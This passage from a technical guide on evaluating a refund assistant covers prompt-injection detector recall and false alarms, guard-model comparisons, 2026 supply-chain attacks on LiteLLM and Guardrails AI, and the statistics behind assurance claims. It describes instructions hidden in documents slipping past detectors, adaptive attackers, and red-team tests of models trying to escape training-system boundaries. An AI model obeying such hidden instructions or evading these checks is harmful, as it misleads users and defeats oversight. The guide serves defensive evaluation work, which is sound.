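Suppose the company adds a second detector with a recall of 80%. If the two make their errors independently, the share of attacks that both miss is

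0.10 × 0.20 = 2%

If the second detector misses everything the first one misses, the combined figure stays at 10%, and the company has paid for it without catching any more attacks. The developer can't tell which case applies from the two recall figures alone, and has to run both detectors on the same attacks and count how many of the first one's misses the second one catches.

The second detector also raises false alarms. The table assumes that its false positive rate is 1% too and that all errors are independent:

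| Flag a message when | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first detector flags it | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| Either detector flags it | 98 | 1,988 | 4.7% |
| Both detectors flag it | 72 | 10 | 88% |

The 88% that makes requiring both detectors attractive for automatic blocking depends on their errors being independent. A customer who writes "please ignore my last message, I gave the wrong order number" could easily set off both. If they always flagged the same harmless messages, requiring both would leave all 999 false alarms.

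Meta's AgentDojo results give a rough idea of how much two scanners' errors overlap. PromptGuard alone let through 43% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and AlignmentCheck alone let through 16%. If their errors were independent, using both would have left an attack success rate of about 1.2%. If PromptGuard had caught none of the attacks that AlignmentCheck missed, the rate would have been 2.89%. The measured rate was 1.75%, which is closer to independence. This makes sense because PromptGuard reads incoming text, while AlignmentCheck checks actions.

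### Recall on unfamiliar attacks

Meta reports that the larger PromptGuard 2 catches 97.5% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Outside researchers have measured much lower recall at the same false positive rate. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports 52.7% on its own set of attacks. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), no method caught more than 12.5% of attacks, and two versions of PromptGuard missed over 90% at their default thresholds.

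The tests used different kinds of attacks. Meta used a private collection of explicit jailbreaks, which PromptGuard 2 is designed to catch. Most of the attacks in *From Detection to Decision* came from BIPIA, a dataset of instructions hidden in material such as emails. These instructions can look like ordinary requests, and so could one hidden in the shop's policy document, so the lower figures are probably the better guide for the refund assistant.

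Attacks made up 88.2% of the texts in *From Detection to Decision*, so any precision measured on that mix would be far higher than the precision on the shop's traffic.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy at 85.3%. It scored 91.0% on prompts from public attack datasets but 33.8% on 145 prompts Young wrote for the study.

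Young suggests that some of the public prompts may have been in the training data. The new prompts may also be harder, since many disguise a harmful request as business or research. Young puts the margin of error with only 145 prompts at about eight points, which is far smaller than the drop. One version of Granite Guardian lost only 6.5 points, but a detector that did badly on both sets would also have a small gap.

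The Llama Guard models passed 97% to 99% of the harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of the harmful ones. Many of the harmful prompts were jailbreaks, which Llama Guard has no dedicated way to detect, according to *AprielGuard*. Two other guard models sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it, so an application should treat any output other than an expected label as a failed check.

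*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested two injection classifiers on unfamiliar datasets. Protect AI's classifier, which LLM Guard uses, caught 8% of injections hidden in documents and flagged 4.2% of harmless texts. Deepset's classifier caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless texts.

The same paper, which also proposes its own detector, shows that a general language model's results depend heavily on its prompt. With four prompts, one Llama model caught between 11% and 93% of hidden injections. The prompt that caught 93% also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

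All these tests used fixed sets of prompts, and attackers who adapt to a particular detector do much better than such tests suggest.

### False alarms on ordinary data

Agents spend much of their time reading the results of their own tool calls, which look quite different from customer messages. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) ran injection detectors on harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service:

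| Detector | AgentDojo outputs flagged | τ-bench outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI's classifier | 30.1% | 66.9% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.6% or less | 0.0% |

The τ-bench outputs are structured records, much like the shop's order data. Protect AI's classifier flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, so a developer who tested it on ordinary text would have had no warning. False alarms also accumulate over a task, because an agent usually reads several outputs before it finishes. On AgentDojo, flagging 30.1% of outputs would have stopped 69.1% of tasks.

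PromptGuard 2 did very well in that test but badly on long documents. *LongPIBench* (2026) measured its false positive rates on synthetic documents: 41% for job applications, 75% for papers for review and 95% for emails. Length may be part of the reason, because PromptGuard 2 reads at most 512 tokens at a time and developers have to split long documents into pieces. If each of 40 pieces has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the document has a 33% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99^40).

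The shop's developer can test for both problems by running the detector on a few hundred real order records and on every page of the current policy document. None of these should contain an attack, so every flag is a false alarm.

### Developers' own comparisons

The figures in this part come from developers who compared their own guard models with others. The developers chose the datasets and settings, so the scores they report for rival models need as much caution as the scores for their own.

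*RealGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 and 4 each caught about 63% of harmful requests and 53% of harmful replies. These rates are far above Young's figures for the same family, probably because Young's test contained many jailbreaks.

Some guard models flag harmless prompts because they contain suspicious words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guard models on NotInject, a dataset of harmless prompts that contain words common in injections. Granite Guardian flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. On the prompts with three, Qwen3Guard flagged 3.54% and Llama Guard 4 flagged 2.65%. Each group has only about 113 prompts, so 10.62% is 12 false alarms and 2.65% is three.

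Wang and Li tested guard models on WildGuard, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, in English and in Chinese translation. The table gives F1 scores:

| Guard model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 76.4 | 70.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 73.0 | 65.6 |
| NVIDIA's NemoGuard | 81.6 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict mode | 88.9 | 88.0 |
| OpenGuardrails (their own) | 86.8 | 84.7 |

NemoGuard performed better than Llama Guard 3 in English but worse in Chinese, so a business with customers in both languages can't choose between them on English scores alone. Model size can matter too. Meta translated its jailbreak test into eight other languages and measured AUC, the probability that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless text. The smaller PromptGuard 2 model's AUC fell from 0.995 in English to 0.942 on the translated set, while the larger model's rose from 0.98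 to 0.995.

### How long the checks take

Most of the published delays also come from developers. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports median times of 21 milliseconds for the smallest Llama Guard 3, 63 for the 8-billion-parameter version, 86 for Llama Guard 4 and 97 for Qwen3Guard-4B. These times are for one request at a time, and a busy server would take longer.

Hardware and text length affect these figures a good deal. Meta measured 92 milliseconds for the larger PromptGuard 2 on a data-centre GPU with 512-token texts. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* reports 31 milliseconds for PromptGuard 2 on an Apple M4 Max chip, but half of its documents had 37 words or fewer. The shop should time a detector on its own machines with its own policy pages.

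AlignmentCheck is much slower because it calls a large model after every step. In an example from Meta, two checks took 0.86 and 1.49 seconds. At that speed, checking six steps would add five to nine seconds. Meta recommends the full check for agents that handle sensitive data or critical actions, and is looking into running it only at risky moments.

The refund assistant's application has to finish checking a customer's message before it calls `pay_refund`, because the shop may not get the money back if the message fails the check. The main model can write its answer while the check runs, as long as the application holds the answer back until the result arrives.

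## Compromised packages and a withdrawn service in 2026

A test or guardrail package can read almost everything the program loading it can read. On the shop's servers, that includes the language model key, the database password and, if `pay_refund` runs in the same program, the payment credentials. In 2026, attackers published malicious versions of the validation package Guardrails AI once, and did the same twice with LiteLLM, a Python library that many tools use to call models. All of these versions stole credentials. In the same year, OpenAI announced that it would close Evals, a service where developers stored and ran their tests.

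### Why attackers want these packages

LiteLLM gives an application a single interface to models from many companies, so one installation may hold a key for each company. Researchers at the security company Sonatype, quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), point out that an attacker can collect these keys from the installation without breaking into the model companies. The thief can immediately use a stolen key to run models at the victim's expense.

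Test packages also run in CI services, which often publish new versions as well as test them. If the shop's CI job holds a release token, a thief can use it to put malicious code into the shop's own software. If the victim maintains an open-source package, the thief can publish a malicious version to all its users and steal more release tokens from them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes this cycle as continuing as long as it yields new credentials.

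### LiteLLM in March

The March attack began with Trivy, a software vulnerability scanner from the company Aqua. Aqua had disclosed an earlier breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it didn't revoke all the old ones at the same time. An attacker with a token that still worked could have copied the new credentials during the few days this took. On 19 March, attackers compromised Trivy.

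LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build, and the attackers obtained a token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* lists a shared environment for all build steps as one of three contributing causes. On 24 March, the attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* reports that the project's GitHub repository had no matching releases. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, discovered the malware after the package crashed inside his code editor.

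LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the two compromised versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's duration fits the download count better. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. That many downloads in 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute, while over 152 minutes they average about 780, or 46% of the normal rate. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installations fetched the newest version.

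Download counts don't measure the number of victims, since one CI service may download the same package dozens of times a day. Estimates of the damage are also uncertain. The most common figure is the 2,500 organisations in eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026). But SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an analysis by a security company, finds that 95% of the affected organisations were exposed before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared, during a five-day collection run. Trivy was compromised five days before those versions appeared on 24 March. If SOCRadar is right, LiteLLM's packages account for perhaps 125 of the 2,500 organisations, and most of the others probably lost their credentials through Trivy or another earlier attack.

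### A package that nobody chose

Some people who installed the March versions had never decided to use LiteLLM. Suppose the shop's developer installs an invented package called `policy-tests`:

```text
policy-tests==2.4          chosen by the developer
└── model-client==1.9      required by policy-tests
    └── litellm>=1.80      required by model-client
```

The developer has pinned the version of `policy-tests`, but the last line accepts any LiteLLM version from 1.80 on. A fresh build at 11:00 UTC on 24 March would have installed a malicious version. The command `pip show litellm` shows whether LiteLLM is installed, and its "Required-by" line lists the package that requires it.

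LiteLLM used the Trivy scanner only to check its own releases, so Trivy does not appear in this tree. The shop also depended on Trivy, even though a list of its installed packages would not include it.

### Guardrails AI in May

At about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May (01:00 UTC on 12 May), an attacker published version 0.10.1 of Guardrails AI on PyPI. Researchers identified it within about two hours and PyPI quarantined the project, according to *PYSEC-2026-206* (2026), an advisory in the open vulnerability database OSV. A shop that rebuilt its assistant every night at 02:00 UTC with the newest packages would still have installed it.

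OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026) attributes the attack to TeamPCP, the criminal group also linked to the March attack. The malware used stolen credentials to spread to every other package it could reach. LiteLLM reported in May that the same campaign hit more than 170 packages on npm, the public index of JavaScript software, and two on PyPI.

Guardrails AI's maintainers saw no requests from version 0.10.1 to their servers and no evidence that user data had left through their systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because attackers would normally send stolen keys to servers they control.

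The advisory is inconsistent about which versions are safe. Its text describes 0.10.0 and 0.10.2 as safe, but its machine-readable list marks every version up to 0.10.1 as affected, so a dependency scanner that relies on the list would raise a false alarm about 0.10.0. The advisory did not appear until 5 June, 25 days after the attack, while the separate malicious-package record was available within about five hours. Developers should check that their scanner reads both kinds of record.

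### LiteLLM again in October

After March, LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that replaces a long-lived release token with short-lived ones. It also signed its container images. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, it restricted publishing to one account tied to a particular office laptop. In the week of the second attack, however, it had temporarily widened publishing rights so that two engineers could send customers daily fixes.

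On 21 October, LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0, as LiteLLM puts it. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces the cause to May, when the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key. In October, an unidentified attacker used the key to get into the tool and take a token that gave control of all LiteLLM's GitHub repositories.

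Help Net Security's early article, *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), repeats LiteLLM's first theory, that the attacker found engineers' tokens in the logs of an exposed server. LiteLLM replaced that theory on 23 October. In its first report, LiteLLM also said that the attacker used one engineer's account to change the release process and another's to approve the change. If so, requiring a second person to approve a release didn't help, because the attacker controlled both accounts.

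The malicious version stayed on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be run with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. By late October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach, so the harm to victims is unclear.

### The closure of OpenAI Evals

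An abandoned package such as LLM Guard keeps running on the developer's own machines, but a hosted service stops when its owner turns it off. OpenAI's Evals stored developers' test data, graders and results on OpenAI's platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced the closure on 3 June, set existing evaluations to become read-only on 31 October, and scheduled the shutdown for 30 November. On 18 November, OpenAI listed the service as read-only and still planned to shut it down on 30 November, but this doesn't confirm that the service went offline that day.

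The 180-day notice period was reasonable, but only part of it was useful. In its migration guide, OpenAI (2026) describes recreating each evaluation by hand in another tool. It warns that similarity scores may differ and advises developers to validate a recreated grader before relying on it, especially if it uses a judge model.

The easiest way to validate a new grader is to run it beside the old one. If the shop had moved in September, it could have graded its 300 saved replies in both systems. If 285 verdicts had matched, the developer would have had to read only the other 15 replies. Once Evals was read-only, the developer could presumably compare the new grader only with verdicts the service had already stored.

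A locally installed harness can fail for the same reason if its judge is a hosted model. OpenAI scheduled gpt-3.5-turbo to shut down on 23 October, but DeepEval's versions of the Ragas metrics used it by default until November. Tests that relied on that default probably didn't work between the shutdown and the November change.

### The owner of the recommended replacement

OpenAI recommends Promptfoo as the replacement for Evals, but its migration guide doesn't mention that OpenAI owns Promptfoo. OpenAI therefore controls a tool that its customers use to look for weaknesses in its models and to compare them with competitors' models.

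OpenAI has committed to keeping Promptfoo open source and usable with other providers' models. The commitment doesn't cover which judge model Promptfoo uses by default, which attacks the maintainers add first, or how soon they support a competitor's new model. These choices could favour OpenAI even if nobody intends it, because employees notice problems with their own company's models sooner.

None of this is evidence that anyone has distorted a result. Promptfoo's code is public and runs on the developer's machine, so outsiders can inspect it far more easily than they could inspect Evals. If OpenAI neglected the project, other people could maintain it from the released code.

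The shop can reduce the problem by naming the judge in its configuration instead of accepting the default. If it is choosing between an OpenAI model and a competitor's, the judge should come from a third company, and staff should label a sample of replies from each model. The developer could also move to Inspect or DeepEval, which would keep the tests in Python. This may not take much more work, since OpenAI's guide already involves rebuilding the evaluations by hand.

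### Locked versions and hashes

A lock file lists the exact version of every package, including the indirect ones, with a hash of each file. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and an installer that checks it will refuse a file that has changed. For the shop, an entry has this form:

```text
litellm==1.82.6 \
    --hash=sha256:<fingerprint of the file>
```

Tools such as `uv lock` and `pip-compile --generate-hashes` write these files. `pip freeze` does not, because it records versions without hashes. If the shop had locked version 1.82.6, it could have rebuilt the assistant all day on 24 March without installing the malware.

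A matching hash shows only that the file is the same one the developer locked. A developer who refreshed the lock file during the attack would have recorded the malicious file's hash. Later builds would have failed because PyPI had removed the file, but a company that stored its own copies of packages would have continued installing the malware, and the hash would have matched every time.

Lock files for Python packages also don't cover container images. LiteLLM's official image was safe in March because its packages had fixed versions, but in October the image itself was malicious, and the tags `latest` and `main-stable` pointed to it for more than two hours. Maintainers can point a tag at a different image, and so can an attacker who has their credentials. The shop should identify images by their digest, which is a hash of the contents. PyPI similarly recommends using commit hashes instead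 of tags for tools that run in CI.

### Waiting a few days

All three attacks ended within hours:

| Package | Malicious versions | Published in 2026 | Time until discovery or removal | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 1.82.7, 1.82.8 | 24 March | 2 h 32 min until quarantine | Over 119,000 |
| Guardrails AI | 0.10.1 | 11 May | About 2 h until discovery | Not reported |
| LiteLLM | 1.107.0 | 21 October | 1 h 44 min until removal from PyPI | About 49,000 |

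A developer who waited even one day before installing new releases from PyPI would have avoided all of them. The installer `uv` can enforce a delay with two lines in the project's configuration file, here for three days:

```toml
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "P3D"
```

The delay also postpones fixes. FutureSearch, whose engineer had found the March malware, began staying a release or two behind on LiteLLM. The company admits that it later hit a billing bug the maintainers had fixed three weeks before its deployment. An old version of a guardrail can itself be dangerous. For example, a team whose copy of NeMo Guardrails still treats unreadable safety results as passes shouldn't wait long to install the fix.

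PyPI therefore advises developers to combine the delay with vulnerability scanning. Two common update services, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the delay for security fixes by default.

A second objection is that somebody has to install a release first. McMahon found the March malware because it ran on his machine, and if everyone waited three days, such chance discoveries would happen three days later. The objection is only partly right, because PyPI also works with researchers who scan new packages without waiting for a victim. But a delay won't help against malware that both the scanners and the early users miss.

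### Separate credentials for each job

Developers can also limit what a malicious package finds. In March, the shared build environment put LiteLLM's scanner too close to the credentials for publishing releases. The shop can give each job only what it needs:

| Job | What it needs | What to keep away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Security scan | The source code | All keys |
| Release tests | A model key with a low spending limit | Deployment and payment credentials |
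| Deployment | A short-lived deployment token | Model keys and payment credentials |
| Live assistant | A model key and access to orders | Payment credentials |
| Refund service | Payment credentials and access to orders | Model keys |

The last two rows require a change to the shop's design. Giving the payment credentials only to `pay_refund` doesn't protect them if the function runs in the same Python process as a guardrail package, because code can usually read any secret in its own process. The developer should run `pay_refund` as a separate service, with as few outside packages as possible. Malware in the assistant could still request refunds from that service, but the service would apply the 30-day rule and the limit on the amount. The service also has to verify the customer's login itself, since the malware could send a false customer number.

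Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. The key that LiteLLM exposed in May still worked in October, when a one-hour token would have long expired. However, malware can use a token within seconds, and short-lived release tokens gave no protection once the October attacker controlled the pipeline that requests them.

After a key leaks, the developer has to revoke it, because deleting the file that contained it doesn't stop anyone who has copied the key. If several keys leaked, it is safest to revoke them all at once and then issue new ones, though this may cause a short outage. Trivy's maker failed to revoke its keys all at once.

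Upgrading to a clean version doesn't undo the theft. Anyone who installed LiteLLM 1.107.0 should assume that every credential on the machine was stolen, replace them all from a different computer, and rebuild the machine from a clean copy.

### What a signature proves

Signed provenance is a digitally signed record of the source code and build process that produced a package. It helps users spot a release made outside the project's normal process. If LiteLLM had already been publishing these records in March, their absence from versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 could have warned careful users.

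In October, the normal release process produced the malware, so a valid signature did not protect users. npm packages in the May campaign also carried signed provenance. A signature identifies who or what made a file, but an attacker who takes over a project's release system can sign whatever that system builds.

The October build record for LiteLLM's container image named its source as `Berri-AI/litellm`, while the real repository is `BerriAI/litellm`. A program checking for an exact match would have rejected the image, though a person could easily overlook the extra hyphen. The official source code for version 1.107.0 contained no malware, so comparing the package with that source would also have revealed the difference.

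Since 15 November, LiteLLM has signed its releases without a stored key. This leaves no signing key to steal, but it wouldn't by itself stop an attacker who controls the pipeline.

### Keeping the tests, and noticing when they stop

When a service closes, a developer can replace the software far more easily than the test data. The shop should keep its questions, expected answers, grading instructions, past replies, verdicts and the name of the judge model as plain files in its own repository. The staff's labels are the most valuable, because a new grader needs them for calibration and a script can't regenerate them. The developer should first mask customers' names and addresses, or an export can spread personal data to every machine that runs the tests.

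A harder problem is a test that stops running without anyone noticing. Suppose a script requests failed cases from a hosted service, gets an error because the service has closed, and treats the error as an empty list. The release gate then counts zero failures and approves the new version. In FutureSearch's similar billing fault, a program found no cost data, logged this and exited as if it had succeeded.

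A known-bad case makes such a failure visible. The developer saves a reply that is plainly wrong, such as one telling a customer that unworn boots are refundable for only 14 days, and has the harness grade it in every run with the 200 ordinary cases. The gate then requires that the bad reply fails:

```python
import json

with open("results.json") as file:
    passed = {r["id"]: r["passed"] for r in json.load(file)}

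if len(passed) != 201:
    raise SystemExit("Some cases did not run")
if passed.pop("known-bad") is not False:
    raise SystemExit("The grader did not reject a wrong reply")
if sum(passed.values()) < 190:
    raise SystemExit("Too many cases failed")
```

If the grader approves everything, the second check stops the release. If the grader never ran, the results file is missing or incomplete, and the script stops with an error. The CI job has to delete the old results before each run, or the script could approve today's version using yesterday's results. The same idea works for guardrails. Besides testing the $800 proposal that the guard must reject, the developer can send a forbidden message through the live application's full path once an hour and raise an alarm if it gets through.

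Catching one blatant error doesn't show that a grader is accurate, because it may reject the 14-day reply and still miss a subtler mistake about gifts. This test also doesn't protect against malware in the build system, since code that can steal the model key can probably rewrite `results.json` too. After a compromise, the developer should rerun the whole gate on a clean machine and ignore any passes recorded while the malicious package was installed.

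## What toolkit results can support in an assurance claim

An assurance claim depends on evidence that other people can check. Toolkits supply plenty of it as logs, scores and records of blocked calls. Using this evidence to make a claim about real customers always involves an assumption, and a developer who leaves it out of the claim is usually promising too much.

### Four claims about the refund assistant

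| Claim | Evidence from a tool | Assumption linking them | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every refund proposal that reaches the payment code has a four-digit order number and a whole-dollar amount | Guardrails AI raises an error on malformed proposals sent as a test | Every proposal goes through the guard, and a failed check stops it | A second route to the payment code, or `on_fail` left at `noop` |
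| The assistant never refunds more than the customer paid | `pay_refund` rejects excessive, repeated and simultaneous requests in tests | Only `pay_refund` can send money, and the order records are right | Another program with payment credentials, or a wrong price in the database |
| At least 99% of replies contain only statements that the retrieved policy supports | A judge model finds no unsupported statement in 300 sampled replies | The sample resembles real traffic, and the judge misses few errors | A new kind of question, a change of model, or a misreading that the judge shares |
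| Instructions hidden in a policy page can't make the assistant issue a refund | A garak or PyRIT run ends without a success | Attackers have nothing better than the tested attacks, and the scorer notices every refund | One new attack that works |

No sample could justify the words "every" and "never" in the format and refund-limit claims. Code that anyone can read supports them instead. For the refund limit, the developer can also test every case. If prices, earlier refunds and new amounts are in whole dollars up to $200, there are about eight million combinations (200 × 201 × 200), which a computer can try in minutes. This fully checks the arithmetic, but not whether the lock works or whether the shop recorded the right price.

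The faithfulness claim is statistical, so it needs a number. It can be true even when the retrieved policy is out of date, as in the earlier example of the 14-day limit.

The claim about attacks is the weakest of the four. Its evidence is that somebody looked for a successful attack and didn't find one, and that result depends on how hard they looked.

### No failures in 300 tests

If the assistant fails a share p of requests, the probability that n independent, randomly chosen tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

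(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. If the failure rate were above the limit, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in 20.

| Tests, all passed | 95% upper limit | Failures still possible in 100,000 similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 13,900 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

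The assistant's failure rate may be well below the limit, since 300 clean tests are also consistent with a rate of zero. Only more tests can narrow the range. If a test conversation costs ten cents, the tests in the second row cost $30 and those in the last row cost $3,000.

A single failure raises the limit from about 3/n to 4.7/n, so a shop with one failure in 300 can claim only that the rate is below about 1.6%. An imperfect scorer also raises the limit. If the judge catches 80% of bad replies, as in the earlier example, the limit after 300 clean verdicts is 1.25% (3 / (0.8 × 300)).

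### Requests unlike the tests

The table's results apply only to "similar requests", meaning requests like those tested. Suppose 5% of the shop's customers ask about gifts and the 300 test cases include no gift questions. The tests then put no limit on the failure rate for gift questions. If the assistant fails all of them and 1% of everything else, its overall failure rate is about 6%. Including gift questions in proportion would mean only 15 of the 300 cases, and even if the assistant passed all 15, its failure rate on gift questions could still be 18%.

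Real conversations can also be longer than the test conversations. If the 300 test conversations have three customer messages each, the developer has tested 900 messages and can put the failure rate per message below about 0.33%. At that rate, a conversation of 12 messages would go wrong about 3.9% of the time. This estimate assumes that the twelfth message is no riskier than the first, but models may well lose track of earlier details.

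OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the same problem in a far more capable system, a model trained for long-running tasks and in limited internal use. Staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access, then built new tests from the incidents. It concluded that an evaluation is most useful when it matches the mix and length of real tasks. It also found that doing better on these new tests led to safer behaviour in use. The shop can apply the same lesson with little effort by drawing its test cases at random from last month's conversations, with names masked, instead of inventing them.

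### Changes after testing

The bound applies only to the version of the assistant that was tested. If the developer adds a line to the prompt telling the model to be more generous to regular customers, the 300 clean results come from a system the shop no longer runs. The same is true after a change to the model, the search index, a guardrail's threshold or the refund policy. A claim should therefore name all of these, with dates or version numbers, so a reader can tell whether it still applies.

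Running the 300 cases again restores the bound only if they are still a fair sample. After the developer changes the prompt to fix a failed case, the assistant will probably pass that case even if it handles similar questions no better. Those cases remain useful as regression tests, but to support the claim the developer needs new cases that nobody consulted while making the fix.

Testing several versions until one passes causes a subtler error. A version with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 random tests without a failure. If the developer tries ten such versions, each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Shipping that version with the claim "below 1%, with 95% confidence" would be wrong, even though every number in its log is correct. The report should therefore include the number of versions the developer tested.

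Teams can also gather evidence after release. If staff read 100 randomly chosen conversations a week and find nothing wrong for ten weeks, those 1,000 conversations lower the upper limit on the failure rate to 0.3%. If the model changed in the fifth week, only conversations after the change count as evidence for the new version.

### Someone searching for failures

The formula assumes that requests are drawn at random, but an attacker chooses them and can keep trying. A run of 300 attempts with no successful attack is barely enough to rule out an attack that works once in 100 tries. As the section on garak and PyRIT showed, an attacker who repeats such an attack enough times is almost certain to succeed.

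Even a much rarer fault can matter. If one ordinary message in a million triggers an undeserved refund, 300 random tests will almost certainly miss it. But a customer who happens to find that message can post it on a forum, and many others may then send it.

Evidence about attacks therefore has to describe the search for weaknesses, including who attacked the assistant, for how long, what they knew about its defences and whether they could adapt. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one such search, in which teams of the company's strongest models continuously try to reach the internet or escape other security boundaries in its training systems. For the shop, two days of attempts by a tester who has read the prompt and the rail configuration would be better evidence than another thousand stored prompts. It would still not justify the word "can't" in the table's last row.

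### What official guidance asks for

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US federal standards agency NIST, introduces AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST states that such evaluations "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the federal government, the draft recommends that evaluators report standard errors or confidence intervals, qualify their claims and avoid generalising beyond what they tested. Under that advice, the shop could write that version 2.3 gave no wrong deadline in 300 sampled questions, with an upper limit of 1%, but not that the assistant is accurate.

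Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and points to a gap between benchmark results and results in use. It draws on the researchers' own work on agent reliability, which covered 14 models and more than 500 runs. The criticism is fair for a refund assistant, since two assistants with the same 95% pass rate can fail differently. One may always fail on gifts, which the shop can route to staff, while the other fails unpredictably.

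In AI 800-3, published in February 2026, NIST evaluated 22 models on three benchmarks with a method that estimates how difficult each question is and how well each model performs. In many cases, this method measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. But a narrower interval around a benchmark score doesn't account for kinds of question that the benchmark leaves out.

A third NIST draft, AI 200-2, comes closer to the shop's needs. It sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build evaluations around their own objectives instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). NIST (2026) took comments on it until 6 October. The draft discusses Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being useful once people start aiming for it. Corporate Compliance Insights, a publication for compliance staff, takes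 this as a warning that a passing score can create misplaced confidence.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union, has also published a guide for outside evaluators, *Best Practice* (2026). The network advises them to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample and, if the model will serve customers, to approximate real prompts, conversational style and difficulty. It warns that automation can lead evaluators to favour whatever is easy to score by machine, and it treats automated tests as a complement to other methods. The guide leaves red teaming, most of the special problems of agents and the interpretation of results to other documents, so a shop that followed it perfectly would still lack official advice on two of its four claims, the refund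 limit and resistance to attack.

### Rules for the largest developers

Binding rules mostly concern the companies that train the most advanced models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe two in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The EU's AI Act lets developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing those risks. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

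The EU code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes. An Inspect log with the exact versions and settings provides much of the information needed to reproduce an evaluation. Demonstrating external validity, which means that results carry over to real conditions, requires an argument about the users and their requests that no log contains.

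Neither rule was written for a shoe shop, but a shop can learn from how companies have met them. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from established risk management, and the scores ranged from 8% to 34%. All 12 scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. The study measures written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice. Some frameworks have also changed since the study.

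The lack of risk limits is also a problem when interpreting toolkit results. A faithfulness score of 0.98 can't show that an assistant is safe enough until someone has decided how many misled customers are too many. The shop should write down that limit before it runs the tests, so that the results don't influence it.

### Safety cases

The guidance so far concerns individual tests, whereas a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a whole system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models use it to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. That proposal doesn't cover companies that build products on those models, but the method works at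 any scale.

The shop's top claim might be that wrong refunds will cost less than $2,000 a month. The supporting claims would be that no refund exceeds the price paid, that every refund goes to the customer who placed the order, and that mistaken refunds within those limits are rare. Tests of `pay_refund` would support the first two, and a sample of real refunds would support the third. A reader could then challenge a specific part of the argument, for example by asking who can edit the recorded price.

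In September 2026, OpenAI applied the idea to its own training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) on a frontier model. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

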